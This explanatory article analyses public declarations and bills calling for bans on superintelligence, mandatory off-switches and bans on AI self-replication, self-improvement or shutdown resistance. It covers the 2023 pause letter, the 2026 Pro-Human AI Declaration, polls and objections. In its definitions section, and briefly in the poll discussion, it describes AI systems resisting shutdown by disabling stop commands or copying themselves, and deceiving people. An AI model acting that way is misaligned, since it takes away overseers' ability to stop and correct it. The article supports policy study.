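# Prohibitions in public-interest AI declarations: superintelligence moratoria, mandatory off-switches and bans on self-replication or shutdown resistance

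## What the declarations are and how a prohibition is built

Since 2023, campaign groups, research institutes and gatherings of scientists have published statements asking governments to forbid certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). The statements mainly target superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some also make the narrower demands that powerful systems have a working off-switch and that no system copy itself, improve itself or resist shutdown. In September 2026, members of the British Parliament and the US Congress put forward bills with the same central aim. Neither has become law.

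### Declarations, pledges, bills and laws

A declaration is a public statement of demands, signed by people or organisations, with no legal force of its own. More than 900 individuals and 313 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which demands, among other things, that human operators be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly. A company that sells a system without a way to do this may lose some goodwill, but it breaks no rule by ignoring the declaration.

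In a voluntary pledge, a party promises to limit its own conduct. Several large AI companies have said they would halt or pause development if their technology became difficult to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards, according to US Senator Bernie Sanders's office, cited in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A company that makes such a promise usually also decides when it applies, and can change it. Governments sometimes rely on voluntary commitments too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) can share them with the government before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes that process as voluntary.

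A bill contains definitions and penalties like a law, but it binds nobody until the legislature passes it and, in the United States, the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is still a bill. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

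Binding law is a rule in effect that an authority can enforce with penalties. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, has since February 2025 banned certain forms of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and treats them badly in ways unrelated or disproportionate to that behaviour. A company that does this can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not ban superintelligence.

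### The organisations behind the texts

Four organisations account for much of the drafting.

- The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on biotechnology and nuclear risk as well as AI. Its mission, in Future of Life Institute's *About us*, is to steer transformative technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks.
- ControlAI campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and is a registered non-profit in both Britain and the United States. It briefs legislators and, as ControlAI's *About Us* puts it, has "authored draft bills for the UK and US".
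- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 with the goal of speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem, that is, until they can reliably make such a system pursue the aims people intend for it.
- The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, North America and Europe. The computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started them in October 2023, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counts five meetings so far.

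The four differ in what they would prohibit. MIRI would stop all AI development. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's head, Miotti, asks for a worldwide ban on superintelligence alone and says that AI in general is vital for defence, science and the economy. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 signed a list of red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do, whatever its general ability.

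### The main terms

Superintelligence has no agreed definition. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". ControlAI defines it by power, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their US bill, sets a lower bar. A system would qualify if it matched human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A model that equalled a competent professional in most office work might meet the bill's definition but fall far short of the other two. The wording therefore determines whether a ban applies to a future technology or to products already close to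 market.

Self-replication means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself on other computers without human help. The system would have to obtain its own parameters (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set in training and determine how it behaves), gain access to another machine, and install and start the copy there. Autonomous self-improvement, also called recursive self-improvement, means that AI makes itself or its successors more capable without human direction. The Beijing text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), states under a single heading that no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It extends the rule to the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability. Without that extension, one could argue that a model that built a slightly altered successor had not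 copied itself.

Shutdown resistance is behaviour by an AI system that makes it harder or impossible for its operator to stop it, such as disabling the stop command or starting a copy of itself elsewhere beforehand. An off-switch is the mechanism the operator would use to stop the system. It differs from a kill-switch power, a government's legal power to order an AI system or a data centre shut down. A state could hold this power even if the companies subject to it had no reliable way to carry out the order.

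The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Each operator can switch off their own copy, but nobody can recall the others. Requiring developers to build in an off-switch therefore works quite differently for these models than for models that run only on the developer's own servers.

### Training compute and what 10^25 operations means

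Legislators who want to regulate the most capable models have most often identified them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then multiplying the result by about six.

Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

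6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Training Meta's model took nearly four times 10^25 operations, the figure above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Meta used up to 16,000 specialised chips, each sustaining roughly 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, and all 16,000 would need about 18 days.

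A compute threshold is a limit on this number above which a rule applies. It is practical because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data, and an inspector can check it roughly against the number of chips and the length of the run. The model's capabilities become clear only once it exists, and sometimes only after months of use. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) justified using compute as a proxy on the grounds that most researchers regarded total training computation as a good guide to how powerful a model is.

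That guide has become less reliable over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year. Many recent models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. The IDAIS scientists allowed for some of this by asking for registration of models above certain "compute or capability thresholds", although a capability threshold again requires measuring what a model can do, which is difficult.

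### Five questions for any prohibition

Any rule that forbids something, in AI or elsewhere, has to settle five matters before an official can apply it:

1. What does it forbid?
2. How would anyone recognise a breach?
3. Whom does it bind?
4. What follows a breach?
5. When does the ban end?

English drink-driving law is definite on each. It forbids driving with more than 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath. Police detect a breach with a roadside breath test and confirm it with a more accurate machine at the station. The rule applies to anyone who drives on a road or in another public place. A convicted driver faces up to six months in prison, an unlimited fine and at least a year's disqualification. The offence itself has no end date, but each disqualification does. Most drivers get their licence back when the term ends, but a driver who was at two and a half times the limit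 must also pass a medical examination.

The second method matters most for the AI proposals. A moratorium is a ban meant to last until someone shows that a stated condition, called the lifting condition, has been met.

A ban on superintelligence faces two difficulties that a drink-driving law does not. First, training compute is a proxy for dangerous capability, as breath alcohol is for dangerous driving, but decades of accident records connect breath alcohol to the harm. No such records exist for a technology that has not been built. Second, a drink-driving law can tolerate some breaches, because the police catch offenders afterwards and the roads keep working. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence believe that a single breach could be irreversible, so they want the rule to apply during development. Some bills apply even earlier, restricting precursors, which are the capabilities or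 resources that could lead to superintelligence.

A declaration may not need to answer all five. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has argued that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports this argument and the policy analyst Dean Ball's reply that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark's point seems right for a declaration, which is meant to show how many people want something, but it doesn't help whoever drafts the bill.

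### The 2023 pause letter

The first of these demands to attract wide attention was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they did not act quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on sale.

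The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. By the end of March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. It also had to remove some false names, because the text had circulated on social media before the planned release and pranksters had signed for other people. The number of signatories later passed 31,000.

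The dividing line was vague because OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's training compute, so no other laboratory could tell whether its next model would be "more powerful". The institute responded to this objection by suggesting a compute threshold, but gave no figure. The letter also included no penalties.

No major laboratory announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training a successor to GPT-4 at the time. He did not present this as compliance, and he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. In May Google announced that it was training its next large model, Gemini. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. No government had imposed a moratorium by the time the six months ended in September.

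Opinions differ on whether the letter helped its cause. The institute credited it with creating political will. Mowshowitz, who favours a ban on superintelligence under present conditions, came to think it did damage, because opponents used it for years to mock anyone who warned about future systems. The pause's fixed term was also a defect, which the drafters half acknowledged when they wrote within days that the coordination they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause would have ended before that work was finished, and the laboratories could then have resumed where they had stopped.

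Later texts replaced the fixed time limit with conditions. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in, and the 2026 declaration repeats both conditions. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, described the 2023 letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear time frame and said the 2025 statement sought a broader consensus. Sanders and Casar's bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place.

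A prohibition that lasts until a condition is met cannot expire too early, but somebody has to decide when the condition has been met. The institute's own precedent is the 1970s halt on certain recombinant-DNA experiments. Scientists ended it after about seven months, once a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 had worked out rules for doing the research safely. The people who judged those rules adequate came largely from the field that had stopped work. The 2025 statement and the 2026 declaration would hold rival companies to a similar judgement, but neither text names anyone to make it.

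## The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* sets out 33 principles that cover child safety, monopolies, data privacy and legal liability as well as superintelligence. The prohibitions are mostly in the first of its five parts. The Future of Life Institute published it on 4 March 2026, five weeks after a coalition of unions, churches and campaign groups approved the principles at a meeting in New Orleans.

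### How the coalition wrote it

The meeting ran from 26 to 28 January in a Marriott hotel. Nguyen reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) that about 90 people came and none knew who else would be there until they walked in. The organisers applied the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who attended. The conference website for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* nevertheless lists participants by name, including staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank), MIRI and the protest group PauseAI US.

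The coalition wrote the text over several workshops and finalised it after the New Orleans meeting, according to the institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The institute wrote the preamble. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but could not attend the meeting. Nguyen reports that even the least popular position won approval from 94% of attendees, whom the institute had chosen.

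The institute invited no one from the AI industry. By contrast, its 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 guidelines for AI research, had the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that it had left the companies out deliberately. She said corporate interests had come to dominate other conferences because of their size and money. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, said former colleagues now ran companies that were racing one another with the backing of the US government, the one body that could have restrained them. Excluding the companies probably made agreement easier, but it also meant that none of those that would have to build an off-switch were there to ask how fast it had to work.

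### Who signed

More than 100 people endorsed the text at its release, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; the consumer advocate Ralph Nader; Yoshua Bengio; and Stuart Russell. The organisations that endorsed it included Weingarten's union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, was at first counted among them, but the actual signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. Nguyen's report carries a correction.

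The list of organisations has since grown, and the institute publishes it below its poll results in *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). It includes Public Citizen and Common Cause, two well-known American campaign groups, as well as a Norwegian secondary school, a travel site and an association of audiobook narrators. Several entries appear twice, and a few are private individuals. The total of 313 organisations is therefore only a rough measure of institutional support.

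### The five parts

1. "Keeping Humans in Charge" contains the ban on superintelligence, the off-switch requirement, the ban on certain designs and a call for independent oversight.
2. "Avoiding Concentration of Power" opposes AI monopolies and bailouts, and would require democratic support for major changes to work and civic life.
3. "Protecting the Human Experience" would keep companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and would require safety tests before a chatbot's release and labels on AI-generated content.
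4. "Human Agency and Liberty" would deny AI systems legal personhood and give people power over their personal data.
5. "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies" would make developers and deployers legally liable for defects and, in some cases, expose their executives to criminal penalties.

### "Keeping Humans in Charge", clause by clause

The first part has seven clauses. Two state in general terms that people must keep control of AI, and one would require companies to describe their systems honestly. The other four are specific enough to be checked against the five questions that any prohibition has to settle.

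| Clause | What it forbids or requires | How to recognise a breach | Whom it binds | Penalty | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Superintelligence Race | Forbids development of superintelligence | No test | Nobody by name | None | On scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Off-Switch | Requires a means of prompt shutdown in "powerful" systems | No test | Nobody by name | None | No end |
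| No Reckless Architectures | Forbids designs with any of four abilities | No test | Designers, by implication | None | No end |
| Independent Oversight | Requires review before development of some highly autonomous systems | Absence of a review | Developers, by implication | None | No end |

Under the first clause, development of superintelligence "should be prohibited until" both conditions hold, but the clause does not specify who decides when they do. The Declaration also does not define superintelligence, so it is unclear at what point a company has begun to develop it. Some projects would be easy to identify from their publicity. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had formed a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence" and that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. But an official who relied on such labels would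 miss a laboratory that trained ever more capable general models without using the word, and that laboratory might end up with the same technology.

The off-switch clause covers "powerful" AI systems, whose operators must be able to stop them "promptly". A legislator could define "powerful" by training compute, by scores on capability tests or by the harm a system could do where it is deployed. A small model running a chemical plant might qualify only under the last definition. What "promptly" should mean also depends on the use. A chatbot could probably run for another hour without much damage, but an agent breaking into other companies' computers might do lasting harm in minutes, and its operator would have to find and stop every running copy. The clause also does not say who is responsible for compliance. Its grammatical subject is "AI systems", but software has no legal duties, so a bill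 would have to place the obligation on the developer, the company using the system or the owner of the data centre.

The third clause is the hardest to interpret. It states that AI systems must not be "designed so that they can" copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction. This could apply only to developers who set out to give a system one of these abilities, or also to developers whose way of building a system gives it one unintentionally.

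The difference matters because a system can develop an ability that nobody intended. An agent made to write software and manage servers would have many of the skills needed to copy itself elsewhere, even if its specification never mentioned self-replication. Richardson recounts in *Keep the Future Human* that at the New Orleans meeting Aguirre pointed to models such as Anthropic's Claude as already able to write and improve their own code. On the wide reading, the clause might therefore outlaw products already on sale, depending on how much human direction a system can receive and still count as "autonomous". On the narrow reading, a developer could defend almost any system by showing that nobody had asked for the forbidden ability. Tests would do little to rebut that defence, because they can establish what a system can do but reveal little about what its designers intended.

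Control of weapons of mass destruction doesn't fit well in this list because it depends mainly on what someone connects a system to. Joe Allen of Humans First, a campaign group, told Nguyen that participants had quickly agreed that AI alone should not power lethal autonomous weapons. The published clause is narrower and leaves out conventional weapons.

The clause on oversight comes closest to a working procedure. It would require "pre-development review" of highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious", by someone with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override". An inspector could easily establish that a company had started work without a review, but deciding which systems need one is harder. If the developer judges whether controllability is obvious, it can exempt itself, and if an outside body judges, every developer of an autonomous system has to submit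 its plans first. The reviewer would also have to decide from those plans alone, since there would be no model to test yet. The clause rules out "industry self-regulation" but does not name the reviewer or say whether it should be national or international.

### Executives' criminal liability

The fifth part does contain a criminal penalty, but for different conduct. It would apply to executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems" or for systems "causing catastrophic harm". The penalty would therefore cover a system not aimed at children only after it had caused catastrophic harm.

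An executive who developed superintelligence in defiance of the first part, or sold a powerful system with no off-switch, would therefore face no criminal penalty under the Declaration unless disaster followed. Such a penalty is a poor fit for a ban meant to apply during development. The criminal clause does not cover companies, or engineers and investors who are not executives. Another clause would make developers and deployers liable for "inadequate safety controls", which might include a missing off-switch, but the Declaration leaves open whether anyone could sue over one before suffering harm.

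### What a signature commits a person to

The PDF version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has a sentence above the principles saying that the signatories "agree with the spirit" of what follows. The web version, which has the form for new endorsements, omits this sentence. In either version, signing does not oblige anyone to support a bill or change how they work. The PDF puts only the institute's name on the preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" human beings.

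Two organisations explained in writing what they were endorsing. The Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people's control over their data, strongly supported the overall vision but expected the provisions on liability and competition to "need elaboration". The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported "the spirit of the Principles", affirmed the headings of the five parts and added eight demands, mainly on workers' rights. Its statement did not mention superintelligence or off-switches, so it does not show that the institute is committed to either clause.

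The web version also lists a Mustafa Suleyman, without an affiliation, among its four most prominent signatories. Microsoft's consumer AI chief has the same name. When Bloomberg interviewed him for *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he was working on superintelligence "aligned with human interests" and promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us". If he is the signatory, he presumably thinks his project is compatible with a text that would prohibit superintelligence for now. He could hold that view while agreeing with the spirit of the text, but not under a statute with the same wording.

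### The poll

On 19 and 20 February 2026, the institute and the firm Tavern Research polled 1,004 likely US voters online about the principles. The institute named no other sponsor. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, some of which involved fictional politicians.

According to the Future of Life Institute, 83% agreed that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let human operators shut them down promptly. The architecture clause had 76% support, and oversight before development had 77%. The ban on superintelligence, with both its conditions, had 69% support, while 9% disagreed and 22% neither agreed nor disagreed. Criminal penalties for executives, in the two cases the Declaration sets out, had 77% support.

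The stated margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, which is wide for a sample of this size. The usual formula for a simple random sample gives

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,004) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

A margin of error of 4.7 points corresponds to a random sample of only about 435 people, presumably because the weighting made some respondents count for much more than others. An error of that size could not reverse a result of 69% to 9%, but the differences between 76%, 77% and 83% deserve little attention.

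The wording of the questions raises more serious doubts. Respondents rated their agreement with the Declaration's own sentences, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they hear no objection to it. In other questions they chose between two positions, but one combined human control, protection for children, privacy and corporate accountability, while the other combined fast development with few rules. Someone who wanted both strong privacy law and fast development had no suitable option. Respondents preferred the first position by 80% to 10%. None of the published questions mentioned the possible drawbacks of a ban or what would happen if China ignored it.

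The question on architecture also differed from the Declaration. In the institute's summary, systems must not be "designed to" replicate themselves, whereas in the Declaration they must not be "designed so that they can". The 76% therefore agreed with something closer to the narrow reading, and it is a mistake to cite them in support of the wide one.

The results are good evidence that few American voters object to these ideas when they first hear them. That includes Trump voters, 73% of whom chose the first of the two general positions. The results are weak evidence of how much voters care. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, which has endorsed the Declaration, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships.

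### Objections and the organisers' replies

The most serious objection concerns China. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who supports some safeguards, told CNN that the United States "cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (quoted in NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs*, 2026). If only American companies stopped, the country could lose its lead and someone else might still build superintelligence. The Declaration has no clause on other countries, so it has no response to this argument.

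According to Richardson, Aguirre replied in part in New Orleans, arguing that AI people control may give them power, but superintelligence tends to absorb power, especially if it can improve itself. If he is right, the country that builds it first gains nothing by doing so. His argument depends on the claim that nobody could control such a system. Many of those racing to build one disagree, and a rival government that shared their confidence would carry on. Even if Aguirre persuaded every government, the less advanced systems on the way to superintelligence would still have military and economic value, and a country might fear falling behind in those.

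A second objection is that cautious regulation delays AI's benefits or leaves them to a few. In its summary of both sides, the Improve the News Foundation gives faster drug development and wider access to expertise as examples of these benefits. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told AFP that AI offered "incredible opportunities" and that the problem was the industry's present course (*Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). The four clauses in the first part would allow most medical and scientific uses if the system is controllable. But a company that made an ordinary chatbot would still have to meet many of the demands in the other parts, and the organisers have published no estimate of what that would cost.

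Critics have also questioned the motives of people who call for regulation. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, compared such calls to AT&T's embrace of regulation in 1913, which he said brought the company a 70-year monopoly. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) took him to mean AI companies that endorse safeguards to shut out competitors. The charge is weak against the Declaration, because its drafters kept the companies out and included a clause against their "undue influence" over the rules.

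The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, makes the different accusation that wealthy donors manufactured an apparently popular movement. Its main evidence is about Humans First. It reports that the group's founders worked for the Center for AI Safety, which received more than $12 million from the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz's grant-making organisation. Donor money plays a part in the wider campaign, and the Future of Life Institute chose who came to New Orleans. But a teachers' union and an actors' union have their own members and interests, and Weingarten told Nguyen that her union had independently reached similar views on AI in schools. Javorsky offered the poll as the way to check whether the people in the room represented anyone but themselves.

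### What the coalition has done since

The institute had begun an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, in February. It had a budget of up to $8 million and ran first in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, the institute cannot support candidates. On 9 March it announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This practical result came from the Declaration's concern with children and did not involve superintelligence.

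The political alliance has partly split. Humans First toured Florida with its campaign, and Allen promoted the tour on Bannon's programme, according to Spitfire News. The group later named the Republican activist Amy Kremer chair and decided to work only with conservatives, while its progressive staff left to form a separate group, according to a somewhat approving report in The Dossier. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Aguirre co-founded with Tomicah Tillemann, the businessman Frank McCourt and others, has taken up the cross-party work. It has more than 50 member organisations, coordinates policy work and seeks partners among countries other than the United States and China.

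On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly, a day of speeches and panels in Washington meant to push Congress to act faster. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined, and the other speakers included union leaders, clergy, actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Three days before the event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading laboratories to slow down. The day before it, President Trump posted seven messages about AI and repeatedly called fears about it a "HOAX", as reported in CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*.

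The members of Congress who spoke favoured different remedies. Greg Casar called for a ban on systems "too powerful for humans to control". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, talked about jobs, data centres and human dignity, and wondered whether AI executives who asked for restraint wanted a monopoly. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Their bill calls for independent evaluators of frontier models, which is close to the Declaration's oversight clause but well short of a prohibition. Sanders had also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties the next day, with Tegmark as one of three speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

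## The Statement on Superintelligence and its two conditions

The 2026 declaration takes its conditions for ending a ban on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a much shorter text published on 22 October 2025. The statement is a single sentence below a paragraph of context. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify who would impose the prohibition, on whom or with what penalty, so its practical meaning depends mostly on the two conditions.

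The Statement's two conditions are, strictly, minimum requirements for lifting the ban. The ban is "not lifted before" both are met, so a government could keep it afterwards for other reasons. The 2026 declaration uses the wording "prohibited until", which implies that the ban ends as soon as both are met.

### Who signed, and what they took it to mean

The Statement passed 15,000 signatures soon after its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, and had 134,015 by late March 2026, according to the institute's list of open letters. The institute verifies email addresses and filters out duplicates, which should exclude most false names of the kind that got into the 2023 pause letter. At one stage the Statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

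Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed the Statement. So did Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who later endorsed the 2026 declaration, also signed. The Chinese scholars Zeng Yi and Xue Lan backed the Statement too. Zeng said in a discussion with Bernie Sanders, transcribed by the newsletter Pekingnology, that he backed it because there was still no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

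The signatories interpreted the statement differently. Stuart Russell, in a comment reported by Castanet, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Under Russell's reading, a company could proceed once it had met a safety standard, much as a drug maker does, whereas under the other reading nobody could start until scientists and the public had agreed. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also quoted the actor Stephen Fry and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who both considered superintelligence unnecessary and so presumably would not object to a permanent ban.

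### The poll behind the 64%

The institute released a poll at the same time. According to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel, and weighted the answers to match the national population. The reported margin of error of 2.2 percentage points is probably too small because it does not account for the weighting.

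Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that the possible benefits were enormous and the possible risks extreme, and that many researchers thought such systems could arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matched human experts.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of respondents wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none ever. In Bryson Gillette's report, 30% chose "never", which leaves about 34% who would allow development once someone had confirmed that people could control it. So only about a third of the public favoured the conditional ban that the Statement describes, and nearly as many wanted a permanent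 one.

The institute also reported that only 5% supported the status quo, by which it meant developing superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". About 11% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the status quo. Max Tegmark said in the press release that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes the 11%, another 16% whom the pollsters classed as ambiguous, and people who were not sure.

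Respondents could also support several policies at once. According to the institute, 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development and 64% backed an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. At least 37% must have backed both, although the two policies differ. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development. Some of this agreement probably means little, as with the institute's 2026 poll.

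Among people with high scores on a test of knowledge about current AI, 72% opposed building superhuman systems under present conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But the test gave marks for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so someone who already believed AI was dangerous would have scored well on those questions without knowing much else. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that the public fears AI out of ignorance.

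### Whose consensus, how broad, and on what

Hardin's press release highlighted five Nobel laureates among the signatories. Only Hinton works on AI. Frank Wilczek and John Mather are physicists, Daron Acemoğlu is an economist, and Beatrice Fihn led a campaign against nuclear weapons that won the peace prize. Their support is good publicity, but few of them could assess whether a particular system was controllable. A panel of AI specialists would be better able to judge that, but many of the people who best understand the newest models work for, and own shares in, the companies that built them. Including them would mean letting them judge their employers' products, while excluding them would deprive the panel of essential knowledge.

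The meaning of "broad" is just as open. Suppose that 90% of a panel thought a proposed system perfectly safe, and the other 10% put the chance of catastrophe at one in five. Nine in ten is a broad consensus by most standards. The panel's average estimate of the risk would still be

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%,

and few people would board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing. A workable rule would therefore need a maximum acceptable risk as well as a head count.

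The signatories also differ on what scientists should agree on. Bengio wants them to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether by accident or through misuse. Mowshowitz, who also signed, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would accept a very low but nonzero risk.

### "Will be done" and "can be done"

The 2025 Statement calls for consensus that development "will be done" safely, while the 2026 declaration uses the phrase "can be done". Neither text explains its wording, but the difference could determine when a ban ends.

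To agree that superintelligence "can" be controlled, scientists would only have to agree that there is some way to build one that people can control. To agree that it "will" be, they would also have to predict that, once the ban was lifted, developers would adopt that method, pay for it, follow it correctly and protect the finished system from theft. In early 1986, most nuclear engineers would have agreed that people can run reactors safely. That April, the operators at Chernobyl, with important safety systems switched off, lost control of a reactor with a flawed design.

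If the test is whether superintelligence "can" be built safely, one laboratory with a sound method could end the ban for everybody, even competitors who had no intention of using that method. A licensing law would have to replace the ban on the same day. If the test is whether it "will" be built safely, scientists would have to predict the conduct of companies, inspectors and foreign governments, which computer scientists have no special expertise in. "Will" offers more protection but is much harder to satisfy, since nobody could make that prediction with confidence until regulation was already working. Legislators drafting a bill might do best to divide the question, with scientists judging whether a safe method exists and a regulator judging whether each applicant will follow it.

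### How someone could establish a consensus

The cheapest procedure is a survey of experts. A large survey is practical, since the research group AI Impacts got answers in 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. But the results depended heavily on the wording of the questions. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% until 2116 for machines being able to fully take over every occupation, even though occupations are made up of tasks. A company with enough money could also influence such a survey by helping more of its staff publish and so qualify. And if the law required 90% agreement, slightly more than a tenth of respondents could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

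An assessment body would weigh evidence instead of counting opinions. The closest existing model is the International AI Safety Report, which is written by about 100 experts and chaired by Bengio. Some 30 governments nominate members to its advisory panel. The report summarises research and describes where experts disagree, but does not recommend policies. If governments asked the experts for a yes or no on superintelligence, choosing those experts would become a political contest, and companies would object to a chairman who had signed the Statement. Governments might also insist on approving the text line by line and by consensus, as they do for the summaries of the United Nations climate panel's reports. Under that rule, a single country that had a leading AI industry, or feared one, could block any conclusion.

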